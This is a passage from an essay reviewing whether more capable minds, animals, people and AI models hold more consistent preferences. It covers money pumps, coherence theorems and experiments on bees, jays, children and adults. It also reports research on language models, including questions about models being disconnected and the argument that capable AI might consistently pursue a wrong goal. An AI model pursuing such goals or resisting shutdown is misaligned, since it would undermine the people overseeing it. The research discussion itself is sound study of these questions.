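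The woman can also remember, so she might stop trading as soon as she notices the circle, which would limit her loss to a few pounds. But if she notices only at the third offer, she has already paid £2 to replace C with A, which she likes less.

Foresight can work better than memory. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make the three offers in order and will leave for good if she refuses one. If she reached the third offer holding A, she would pay for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and keeps B for £1, which she thinks is a fair price.

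But the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a persistent dealer can take money even from someone who plans ahead. This dealer calls three times, whatever she said before, and always offers the painting she prefers to the one she has. She knows on the second visit that she will accept the last offer. If she has B at that point, she will end up with C if she accepts and A if she refuses. She prefers C to A, so she would accept. If she refused the first offer and still has C, she will end up with A if she accepts and B if she refuses. She prefers A to B, so she would again accept. On the first visit, therefore, accepting leads to C in the end and refusing leads to A. She prefers C and accepts. Her three decisions follow from her preferences and from correct forecasts, but she ends up with C again and is £3 poorer.

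### What the coherence theorems establish

Some writers on artificial intelligence have used arguments of this kind to predict that highly capable systems will have consistent preferences. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would remove inconsistencies from their own preferences, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility. That is, it will act as if it gave every outcome a score, weighted the scores by probability and chose the action with the highest average. Otherwise, he argues, it will sometimes choose a plan that is worse by its own standards than another available to it. People who make this argument often cite "coherence theorems", such as those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

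Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that coherence alone rules out hardly any behaviour. Whatever an agent does, someone can devise a way of scoring whole histories that ranks that behaviour highest. The woman who pays £3 to move three paintings round her wall may enjoy the change. Her trades count as a loss only if she cares only about the painting she ends up with and the money she has left. To predict how a more intelligent agent will behave, we therefore need to know what its preferences are about, which the theorems do not specify.

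The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems do not prove what people cite them to prove. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. Transitivity is one of those axioms, so the theorem assumes it, and does not show that an agent who violates an axiom will lose anything. The money pump argument is meant to show that loss, but it depends on further assumptions about how the agent chooses over time.

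Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Handfield's imagined patient, who could not rank flu against a migraine even when offered a small bonus, breaks this axiom. Suppose someone similarly cannot rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, with or without an extra £100. She might swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the bonus, and so lose £100 for nothing. She can prevent this by never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap without having to decide how Paris compares with Rome.

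The same rule protects the owner of the paintings. She swaps C for B, but refuses A because she likes it less than C, which she has already given up. She keeps B and loses only £1, however often the dealer returns. But the result depends on which painting she starts with, since someone with the same tastes who began with A would finish with C. Her preferences are still circular, and she has not had to rank the paintings.

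The threat of exploitation therefore gives an agent a reason to acquire a good memory and a sensible rule, but not necessarily a single preference ordering. This supports the hypothesis's claim about kludges more than its claim about growing pressure. Intelligence also makes it easier to remember past offers and work out a rule, so the most capable agents may be the best able to avoid exploitation without changing their preferences.

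### Looking for people who pay

If contradictions regularly cost people money, psychologists should have found evidence of it in their decades of cataloguing them. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the literature for such losses. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitivity, and none showed anyone continually exploiting a person whose choices among three or more options were intransitive. They found 1,036 on preference reversals and the principle that reversals violate, but only four tested whether a reversal cost anybody anything. In those four, trades that exploited the reversals made them either less frequent or less costly. Another 200 publications dealt with the principle that adding a third option should not reverse somebody's preference between the first two, and none demonstrated a cost from violating it.

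They also wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers and asked for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, but only one new study deserved a closer look. Its participants placed hypothetical bets that violated the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either alone. An earlier experiment had found a similar result with real payoffs. Neither study tested whether people would keep betting this way once somebody exploited them.

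Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Most researchers seem to have thought the costs too obvious to measure, and any who looked and found nothing may have had trouble publishing. Looking for money pumps is also an odd way to find losses, because it would miss people like the man with savings and a credit card debt, who loses £180 a year.

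The hypothesis predicts few victims of money pumps because people have defences that work. The view that contradictions were always harmless also predicts few victims, so even solid evidence that nobody gets money-pumped would do little to test the hypothesis. To tell the two views apart, one would have to remove the defences and see whether losses appeared, for instance by hiding the earlier trades from people who normally remember them.

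The little evidence that Arkes and colleagues found suggests that consistency does not make beliefs more accurate, which would have been another reason to value it. In one study, researchers asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's probability estimates were consistent with one another and, separately, whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study, of more than 800 people, those whose choices over time were inconsistent and who violated expected utility theory earned more on average than the rest. Each result comes from a single study, and the first covers only one medical topic.

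Beliefs can be coherent and still disastrous. A person who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 per cent sure that it does, breaks no rule of probability. Arkes and colleagues note that a similar belief in the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who was 99.9 per cent sure that HIV causes AIDS, and 1 per cent sure that it does not, would be incoherent, since the two add up to more than 100 per cent, but would have made far better decisions.

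### Animals that do well by choosing in circles

Arkes and colleagues also argue that a good strategy can produce choices that look inconsistent. They adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a fruit basket goes round a dinner table. A polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left, but takes an apple when two are left. The extra apple has reversed his choice between an apple and nothing, yet he follows the same rule both times: leave the last one for somebody else.

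*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) gives a similar example, using a model of an animal trying to survive the winter. As Arkes and colleagues describe it, the animal can store up to 40 units of energy, burns one unit in each period and dies if it runs out. It can feed in different places, and each meal provides two units. At A it finds food half the time and is safe from predators. At B it finds food 55 per cent of the time, and at C 75 per cent, but with some risk of being killed by a predator. When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

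This happens because the animal's best choice depends on where it can go later. At A it gains one unit per period on average, just enough to replace what it burns. At B it gains 1.1 units and at C 1.5, so an animal that has fallen ten units behind would need about 100 periods to catch up at B, but only about 20 at C. If C is available, the animal can stay safely at A and move to C only after a run of bad luck. Houston and colleagues call this a kind of insurance. B offers much poorer insurance, so an animal that has only A and B should start building up its reserves earlier, while they are still fairly high. Choosing A therefore means something different when the fallback is C than when it is B. A trader could not easily pump the animal by repeatedly changing which places were available, because this would also change the future that each choice depends on.

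McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, reach intransitive choices without relying on changes in the animal's reserves. Their animal tries to gain food as fast as possible over the long run. Foods take different times to eat, and what is available now is a clue to what will be available soon. An invented example shows how this can create a circle:

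| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Energy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose that when A and B appear together, or B and C, both foods stay plentiful for a while. The animal should take whichever gives more energy per minute, so it chooses B over A and C over B. But when A and C appear together, suppose both will be gone after the animal takes one item, leaving nothing else to eat for 20 minutes. Taking A yields 10 units in 25 minutes, or 0.4 a minute, and taking C yields 4 units in 21 minutes, or 0.19 a minute. The animal should therefore choose A over C, which makes its three choices circular.

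The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies the same reasoning to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Because houses take different amounts of time to renovate, she can't rule out house A just because she would choose house B if they were the only two available. However, according to BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational*, preferences become circular only for certain food values and certain probabilities that the foods appear or disappear.

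These models show that natural selection need not favour transitive choices. Each animal pursues one aim throughout, and its choices form a circle only when an observer ignores the circumstances of each choice, so the models don't show that selection favours muddled aims. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), Houston, McNamara and Steer argue that selection should produce rules that perform well, as judged by their effect on reproductive success. A biologist who sees an animal choose in a circle therefore can't conclude that selection has failed to remove a fault. If a more intelligent animal is better at predicting which foods will soon disappear, it may choose in circles more often than a less intelligent one.

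### Keeping a story straight for other people

Other people can penalize inconsistency without trading anything. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) starts from a problem in all communication, that speakers can gain by misleading their listeners. A deer's antlers prove its strength, because a weak deer could not grow them, but few human statements prove their own truth. Listeners therefore have to be vigilant. They judge how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, which children begin to do by age three, and they check what they hear against what they already believe.

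When a new claim conflicts with a listener's beliefs, she can reject the claim, revise her beliefs, or change how much she trusts the speaker. Mercier and Sperber think she usually makes whichever change restores coherence most easily. A speaker she does not trust enough can still persuade her by starting from premises she accepts and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. Singer's argument about famine works this way. He starts from what readers already think about a drowning child rather than asking them to take his word for their duties.

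Listeners are a more ordinary source of pressure to be consistent than a dealer in paintings. A listener who remembers what a speaker said last week can notice a contradiction today, and may then trust the speaker less on every subject. More intelligent listeners would notice more contradictions. But the pressure applies only to what people say aloud, and mostly to what they say to the same audience. A politician who promises lower taxes in one town and higher spending in the next loses no trust until people from the two towns compare the promises.

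Intelligence also makes contradictions easier to explain away. Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments, and that skilled arguers look for reasons to support their views more than for the truth. If so, a clever speaker caught in a contradiction may keep both beliefs by finding a distinction that seems to reconcile them. Social pressure then rewards people for looking consistent, which more capable people can do with less actual consistency.

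Wald and Smith, in *Collectivized Intellectualism*, offer a rival account. They think reasoning evolved to improve each person's knowledge, but for use in groups. In a long chain of reasoning, a small early error carries through every later step and may grow. People find it hard to check their own thinking, but others can often spot the mistake. Wald and Smith cite a well-known logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. People working alone solve it about 20 per cent of the time, but in one study 75 per cent of those who worked in groups solved it.

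If each of two people misses one error in ten, and they miss errors independently, together they will miss only one in a hundred. On this account, a person with good critics can leave some of the checking to them. Wald and Smith compare reasoners to wolves, which hunt in packs and so never evolved the strength to bring down large prey alone. Intelligent companions might therefore reduce the pressure on each individual to be consistent, even while they make the group's conclusions more reliable. This probably depends on whether the companions are trying to help the individual or take advantage of her.

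### Noticing more differences

A more direct objection to the idea that intelligence pushes minds towards consistency is that a more intelligent person may notice more differences between options, and so have more reasons to prefer one to another. However, she may also become better at reducing different qualities to a common measure, such as money or overall usefulness, and options ranked by one measure can't form a circle.

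The choice of flats by rent, size and location shows how this could happen. Someone who notices only rent will never choose in a circle. Neither will someone who notices rent and size and prefers the flat that is better on more criteria. If one flat is cheaper and the other is larger, she finds them tied, so she prefers a flat only if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. Her choices can form a circle only once she also notices location.

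Suppose that each criterion ranks three flats in random order, independently of the others. With three criteria there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, and 12 of them, about 5.6 per cent, produce a circle. As the number of criteria grows, kept odd to avoid ties, the figure approaches about 8.8 per cent. Noticing more qualities therefore makes a circle among three given flats only a little more likely. Considering more flats has a larger effect, because ten flats contain 120 groups of three, any of which could form a circle.

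Giving each flat a total score would still prevent circular preferences. Intelligence might make it easier to weigh the qualities against each other, but each new quality she notices adds to the work. The argument from exploitation does not settle which effect is larger, so this has to be measured across species, people and AI models.

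## Whether more capable minds are more consistent

Each experiment measures a particular kind of consistency. Some test whether a person's choices fit one ranking of preferences, others whether their beliefs could all be true together, and others whether they respond to the same problem the same way twice. A person can easily be consistent in one of these ways but not another. A man who always takes the dish on the left behaves the same way every day, but his choices form a circle if soup is to the left of salad on Monday, salad is to the left of pasta on Tuesday and pasta is to the left of soup on Wednesday. A student who guesses her way through an exam behaves inconsistently without holding any inconsistent beliefs.

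### Bees and jays

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, Shafir (1994) offered 15 bees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other 12 made choices consistent with a fixed value for each flower.

Twelve wild gray jays in Ontario faced a similar test. Gray jays are related to crows and hide food for the winter. To fetch raisins, the birds had to hop into one of two wire tubes, and they presumably felt more exposed to predators the deeper they went. Option A was one raisin 28 cm inside, B was two raisins at 42 cm, and C was three raisins at 56 cm. Each bird chose between each pair of options 50 times. On average, the jays chose A over B 71 per cent of the time and B over C 82 per cent, but A over C only 48 per cent.

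This is not quite a preference cycle, because most of the birds seemed indifferent between A and C. Three leaned towards C, but with 12 birds tested, leanings of that size could be chance. Still, the averages give 0.71 + 0.82 − 0.48 = 1.05, slightly above the limit of 1 for an animal that only switches between transitive rankings. Eight birds were over that limit, and one reached 1.30. The jays may have judged each choice by the extra food on offer. One more raisin was seldom worth going 14 cm deeper, but two more were worth another 28 cm about half the time.

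Hunger can also make a consistent animal look inconsistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* discusses another jay experiment, in which one group of birds took more risks for food than a second group offered the same options. The first group had collected about 25 raisins beforehand and the second about 62, so the first may have needed food more. Hunger is unlikely to explain the pattern in the 12 Ontario jays, because different birds faced the three pairs in different orders.

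If an animal prefers A to B and B to C, a stricter standard requires its preference for A over C to be at least as strong as the stronger of those two preferences. All 12 jays broke this rule, but Shafir reports only three bees that did. The jays, which have much larger brains, therefore appear less consistent, but the two experiments used different options, and the specially built gambles at Warwick showed that the options strongly affect consistency. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes intransitive choices by foraging wasps, and Bateson (2002) describes hummingbirds whose preference for one flower grew when a third flower appeared. These experiments show that inconsistency is widespread, but they don't rank species by it. A fair ranking would need equally hard choices for each species, and it is unclear how to compare the difficulty of a choice that depends on flower depth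 with one that depends on a bird's fear of being eaten.

In a survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one group of people ranked animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more intelligent an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second. I would give this result little weight. People know far more about the conflicting aims of a politician or a university than about those of an ant, so the ant may look more single-minded than it is.

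### Children choosing snacks

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, gave undergraduates and schoolchildren of different ages in Oregon the same 11 lists, each with three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice. The participants circled their favourite on each list, knowing they would get to keep one of their selections.

The researchers then looked for contradictions. Someone who picks one combination reveals that she prefers it to everything else on the list, and these preferences can form chains across lists. If a chain shows that she prefers X to Z, she should not pick Z from a list that also offers a combination with more of one snack than X and no less of the other.

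They also calculated an efficiency index, which measures how serious the contradictions are by how much budgets would have to shrink to remove them. Suppose a shopper with £10 buys basket A on Monday, when basket B would have cost £9. On Tuesday, again with £10, she buys B, when A would have cost £9.50. If her budgets had been just over 5 per cent smaller, she could not have afforded A on Tuesday, and the contradiction would disappear. Her index is therefore 0.95, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent.

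| | Typical age | Average violations | Share with none | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 second graders | 7 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| 42 sixth graders | 11 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| 55 undergraduates | 21 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choices, weighted by popularity | – | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Violations halve between the ages of 7 and 11 and then stop falling, although the undergraduates were more select as well as older. The seven-year-olds' extra violations were also minor, since their efficiency index is almost the same as the undergraduates'. The difference between 7- and 11-year-olds, or between 11-year-olds and undergraduates, might have been larger on a harder test.

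Older children tend to have more schooling and better attention as well as more ability, so Harbaugh and colleagues also compared 37 of the sixth graders with one another. Pupils who scored two standard deviations higher in mathematics made about 0.7 fewer violations on average, but with so few pupils, that could easily be chance. Mathematics scores accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in violations.

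Choosing consistently is also a different skill from reasoning about order. Psychologists test reasoning about order with questions such as "If Ted is older than Bill and Bill is older than Jim, who is older, Ted or Jim?" A 1981 review by Leonard Breslow concluded that children learn to answer such questions between the ages of seven and nine. A child who cannot work out that Ted is older than Jim may still make consistent choices of crisps and juice.

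The researchers had first tried the experiment on graduate students and academics in economics, who recognised the test and were embarrassed at the thought of failing it. Most picked combinations at the end of the list because they knew this would keep their choices consistent, which mattered more to them than getting the snacks they wanted. Their knowledge made them look more consistent without bringing their choices closer to their tastes.

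Some inconsistencies do not fade with age. In *Are adults better behaved than children?*, Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2001) found that even large increases in age do not reduce the endowment effect, people's reluctance to give up what they already own.

### Education, wealth and test scores

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) measured the efficiency index of 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the country's Dutch speakers. Each person made 25 decisions online, each time dividing a budget of points between two accounts with different prices. The computer then paid out only one of the accounts, chosen with equal odds. People could put everything in the cheaper account and risk getting nothing, or spread their points for safety. Any attitude to risk counted as consistent, as long as the 25 decisions fitted one ranking.

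The average index was 0.881, so budgets would have had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove the typical person's contradictions. Other things being equal, people with little education scored 0.026 lower than highly educated people, and people on low incomes 0.033 lower than those on high incomes. The largest gap was by age, with older people scoring 0.051 lower than young people. Older people's longer experience of making choices did not make them more consistent here, though they may also have been less used to moving a pointer along a line on a screen.

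Among 517 households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, households also had about 18 per cent more wealth when the person who managed the money scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency index. The estimate changed little when the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk, past income and conscientiousness. Consistent people may manage money better, but a survey like this can't rule out that some other difference produces both the consistency and the wealth.

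Consistency was only weakly linked to reasoning ability. For 467 of the participants, the researchers had scores on a three-question test of whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer. One question asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The correlation between this test and the consistency index was 0.193, so each accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other. A three-question test is a crude measure of ability, which tends to weaken the correlation, but nothing here suggests that the test measures the same thing as consistency.

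Carelessness could explain even this weak link, because random errors alone make some choices circular. A more careful person would make fewer circular choices without being any better at reconciling her preferences. Choi and colleagues could check this only roughly. People who took longer over their decisions were no more consistent. Another experiment had estimated how often 624 of the same people chose at random, and that measure correlated with the index at only 0.178. So either carelessness varies from task to task, or the experiments measured it badly.

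A high index does not guarantee sensible choices either. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever its price, gets a perfect score, and twenty-nine participants did almost exactly this. But when the first account is more expensive, choosing the second would have given them more points at the same odds.

### Biases that ability reduces

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared students' susceptibility to many biases with their scores on university entrance tests. Their results, collected in 2008, showed that ability predicted some biases but not others. More able students showed less belief bias when judging syllogisms, and more of them solved the puzzle about which of four cards to turn over. But they were about as likely as other students to let an irrelevant number sway their estimates and to favour evidence for their own side of a dispute.

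Their findings on framing help to explain the difference. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people, and a programme will certainly save 200 of them. Many people like the programme when it is described this way but dislike it when told that 400 people will certainly die, although the two descriptions are equivalent. The wording swayed more able students about as much as others when each student saw only one version, but the more able students were more likely to give matching answers when they saw both.

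Stanovich and West's explanation is that ability helps people override a tempting answer only if they notice a reason to do so and know a better rule. Someone who sees both versions of the disease problem may notice that her answers should match, but someone who sees only one has no contradiction to notice, however intelligent she is. This counts against the second line of the argument that intelligence makes inconsistency more harmful, which depends on the assumption that more intelligent minds bring their conflicting beliefs together more often. Within the range of ability found among students, intelligence seems to help people more with resolving conflicts than with finding them.

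### Language models that rank outcomes

Researchers can ask AI models thousands of questions and compare large versions with small ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then drew random groups of three outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a circle.

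Models with higher scores on a general-knowledge exam produced fewer circles. The largest models produced them less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas random answers would do so a quarter of the time. The larger models also had more decisive preferences between outcomes, and a single scale of value described their choices better. Of the results on ability, this one most clearly supports the view that more capable minds have more consistent preferences.

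Part of the improvement may come from less noise. A weak model that tends to answer "A" whatever the options are will give contradictory answers when researchers swap the order. Combining the answers from both orders makes the model look indifferent, and indifferent choices form circles by chance. A larger model that reads both options properly would produce fewer circles even if training had given both models the same values.

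The outcomes were also easier to rank than the gambles that produce circles in people. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes both a parrot and a change in the law will usually differ greatly in value. Circles are more likely when options are close in overall value and each is better in a different way. The computer scientist Yi Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models comparing written answers to the same question did sometimes rank the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. The ranking of competing AI systems therefore depended on which system the researchers used as the baseline.

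Mazeika and colleagues also measured only stated preferences. A model that picks the same option every time may not act on that preference during a long task, or even express it when answering in its own words. Hägele and colleagues removed the fixed options from some AI safety questions and let the models write freely. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave a different response nearly every time.

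### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The main question for Hägele and colleagues was whether AI models fail in the same way each time. They split a model's average error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

They then calculated the share of the error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. An invented example with kitchen scales shows how this share can rise while performance improves. Suppose two sets of scales each weigh 100 g of flour twice:

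| | Readings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scales | 101 g, 107 g | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |
| New scales | 99 g, 103 g | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The new scales have less bias and less variance, but bias has fallen more than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error is unpredictable. Scales that always read 150 g would be perfectly coherent in this sense, but they could not weigh ingredients for baking.

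The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. This could be because harder questions require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The errors in the long attempts were still more incoherent, although the long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones.

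To study size, the researchers used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On easy questions, larger models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance tended to rise with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. The share rose because bias fell faster than variance, and larger models still made fewer errors overall. The result shows that larger models' remaining errors on hard questions are less often the same mistake, but not that larger models behave more erratically.

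The same thing happened in a simpler setting. The researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models learnt where to go faster than they learnt to stay on course. Averaging several answers helps, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of independent answers. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers. But averaging can't help once a system has taken an action such as sending an email or deleting a file.

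Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence is limited, because the tasks had clear right answers and, they believe, training had rewarded roughly what the designers wanted. They acknowledge that if training rewarded the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improved. Their results do not conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make different mistakes each time it tries to solve a hard problem.

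### Sound steps and the wrong film

In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's reasoning holds together within a single answer. They used three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Each model answered the same 866 questions, giving 2,598 responses in total. Answering each question required several facts, and the models received documents that contained all of them.

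One question asked which film had the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B reasoned as follows:

1. Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck*.
2. Jewison was born in 1926.
3. Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give*.
4. Holofcener was born in 1960.
5. Jewison was born before Holofcener.

The model then answered *Please Give*. The documents support its first four steps, and the fifth follows from the second and fourth. Together, these steps establish that the answer is *Moonstruck*, so the model's answer contradicted its own reasoning.

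Two annotators checked each response, and another person settled disagreements. They counted a step as sound if the documents and earlier steps supported it, a looser standard than local validity. In 313 responses, the reasoning as a whole failed to address the question or to establish the answer given. In 145 of these, or 46 per cent, every step was sound. The 145 failures were of three kinds:

- In 69, the reasoning established the correct answer and the model gave a different one, as with the films.
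- In 51, the reasoning pursued something other than what the question asked.
- In 25, the reasoning stopped before it had established the correct answer.

Checking each claim against the documents rarely catches these failures. Chu and colleagues tried three automatic checkers that work this way, each set to wrongly flag at most 5 per cent of good responses. The best caught 41 per cent of the responses with unsound steps but only 11 per cent of the 145. Another checker, which had no access to the documents and tested only whether the reasoning established the answer, caught 43 per cent of the 145, including more than half of those in which the model had proved one answer and given another.

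The larger of the two Qwen models did better than the smaller one on all three sets of questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, an automated judge found that about 10 per cent of the larger model's responses with sound steps still failed as a whole, compared with about 26 per cent for the smaller model. This fits the idea that more capable models are better at putting their conclusions together, though two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

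Further training did not always make the models more consistent. The researchers trained all three models on examples of good reasoning and tested them again on the same questions. After training, responses with only sound steps almost never failed as a whole on the easiest set. On MuSiQue, average accuracy rose from 57 to 73 per cent, and the share of responses with only sound steps rose from 44 to 83 per cent. But the share of those responses that failed as a whole also rose, from about 17 to 31 per cent. A training method that separately rewarded answers for following from the reasoning reduced these failures, but on MuSiQue they remained more common than before training.

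## What people do when shown or charged for their inconsistency

Experiments on consistency usually end without anyone telling the participants that their answers conflict. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic did tell one of theirs, a male college student, and transcribed the conversation. He had chosen between two bets three times, and each time he took Bet B. He had also put a price on each bet three times:

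| | Win | Lose | Average result | His prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points (chance 11/36) | 150 points (25/36) | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 400 points (chance 35/36) | 100 points (1/36) | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

Sarah Lichtenstein first checked that the man stood by his answers. He had no doubts about choosing B and would not change its price, but he might move his price for A by 25 or 50 points. She then pointed out that he had put the higher price on the bet he didn't want. He could see that, and explained that he had priced B at 400 because it could not pay more, and wouldn't take A because he would lose two times in three. He admitted that the pattern was strange and reflected badly on his reasoning, but it did not bother him. When she asked whether he would change anything to make it reasonable, he said it was already reasonable. When she called it contradictory,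 he said that maybe he just liked a sure thing.

She suggested that he lower his price for A below 400. He refused, because A was worth more than that to him and it would be wrong to say otherwise. So she took him through a money pump:

| Trade | He gives | He receives | His points so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 points | Bet A | −550 |
| 2 | Bet A | Bet B | −550 |
| 3 | Bet B | 401 points | −149 |

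He remarked after the second trade that he was losing money, but he sold Lichtenstein B anyway. Then he laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this. He conceded for the first time that his answers didn't fit together and said he "may change something", but needed more time to think. Lichtenstein went through the possibilities with him. He could cut his price for A to 399, but only "to make myself look rational", since he wouldn't part with it for so little. He could choose A instead, but he would be happier playing B. He still hadn't changed any of his answers when Lichtenstein gave up. She said she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him, and he agreed.

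The loss led him to admit a fault, which he had not done on hearing the word "contradictory". But he still could not tell which of his three answers was wrong, and each seemed right to him by itself. He may have overlooked a mistake in his price for A that he would have been glad to correct. He defended the price by saying that 550 was about a third, apparently meaning a third of the 1,600-point prize. That ignores the losses, which lower the bet's average result by 104 points. With the exact odds, A is worth 489 − 104 = 385 points on average, so a price based on that would have been below 400. He seems to have forgotten about losing when he priced the bets, although he had considered it when he chose between them.

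### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The student's answers are a preference reversal, which Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported in 1968. Many people who choose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot, but few make the opposite reversal. Careless answers alone would not obviously produce such a lopsided pattern.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money and clear instructions. Of those who chose the safer bet, 56 per cent priced the long shot higher, while only 11 per cent of those who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found almost the same rates with the student's two bets converted into dollars, so that A, the long shot, could win $16 and B, the safer bet, $4. Leaving out people who priced the two bets equally, 9 of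 the 16 who chose B priced A higher, and 2 of the 14 who chose A priced B higher.

Another group watched each bet played ten times before answering. Only 7 of the 26 who chose B then priced A higher, although with so few people the fall could be due to chance. On average, those who chose B now wanted $5.16 for it and $4.41 for A, so as a group their prices had become more consistent with their choice. But their average price for B was unreasonable, because B never pays more than $4.

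*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) discusses why people's choices between bets can conflict with the prices they put on them. People may price a bet by starting from the prize and coming down to allow for the chance of missing it, usually by too little. This inflates the price of a long shot much more, because that price has further to come down. Or people may have only a rough range of values in mind and pick a number from it. The range for B can't sensibly go above its small prize, while the range for A is wide and includes much higher numbers. Choosing between the bets does not require a number.

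### Charging people for reversals

Other experimenters have charged people repeatedly for their reversals. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, forced anyone whose choices and prices conflicted to make a circle of losing trades. According to Loomes and colleagues, people who faced the same bets again and lost money each time quickly learnt to give answers that nobody could exploit, and did so with new pairs of bets too.

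In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001) found that people who lost money to a money pump because of their inconsistent choices became more consistent even in imaginary choices, with nothing to lose and prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did so mainly by lowering their prices for the long shots. Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren later produced the same effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. Both methods also tended to lower the prices people put on long shots outside this kind of experiment.

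These people did more than correct the answers that had cost them money. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1990 that overpricing of long shots accounts for a large share of reversals, so people who lower those prices are correcting a common cause. But they might also lower them because the experience had made them wary of long shots in general. Someone who had learnt to be consistent would lower her price only until it agreed with her choices, while someone who was merely wary might go too far and put a low price on a long shot that she would still choose over a safer bet.

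Loomes and colleagues doubt that the experiments reveal much about ordinary life. An obvious loss minutes after the decision that caused it is likely to sober anyone, but outside the laboratory such losses come mostly from confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves from those with simple habits, such as ignoring strangers who come to the door or email unexpected offers, which work just as well for people with inconsistent preferences.

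### What markets teach

Loomes and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary trading, without a dealer who exploits reversals, would make people consistent. They divided 175 students at the University of East Anglia into groups of five or seven. The long shot offered a 19 per cent chance of £18 and the safer bet an 81 per cent chance of £4. In selling auctions, the students owned a bet and said what they would accept for it. In buying auctions, they had cash and said what they would pay. The middle answer in the group set the price, and each auction ran for six rounds. At the end, the students chose between the two bets. The number of reversals hardly changed:

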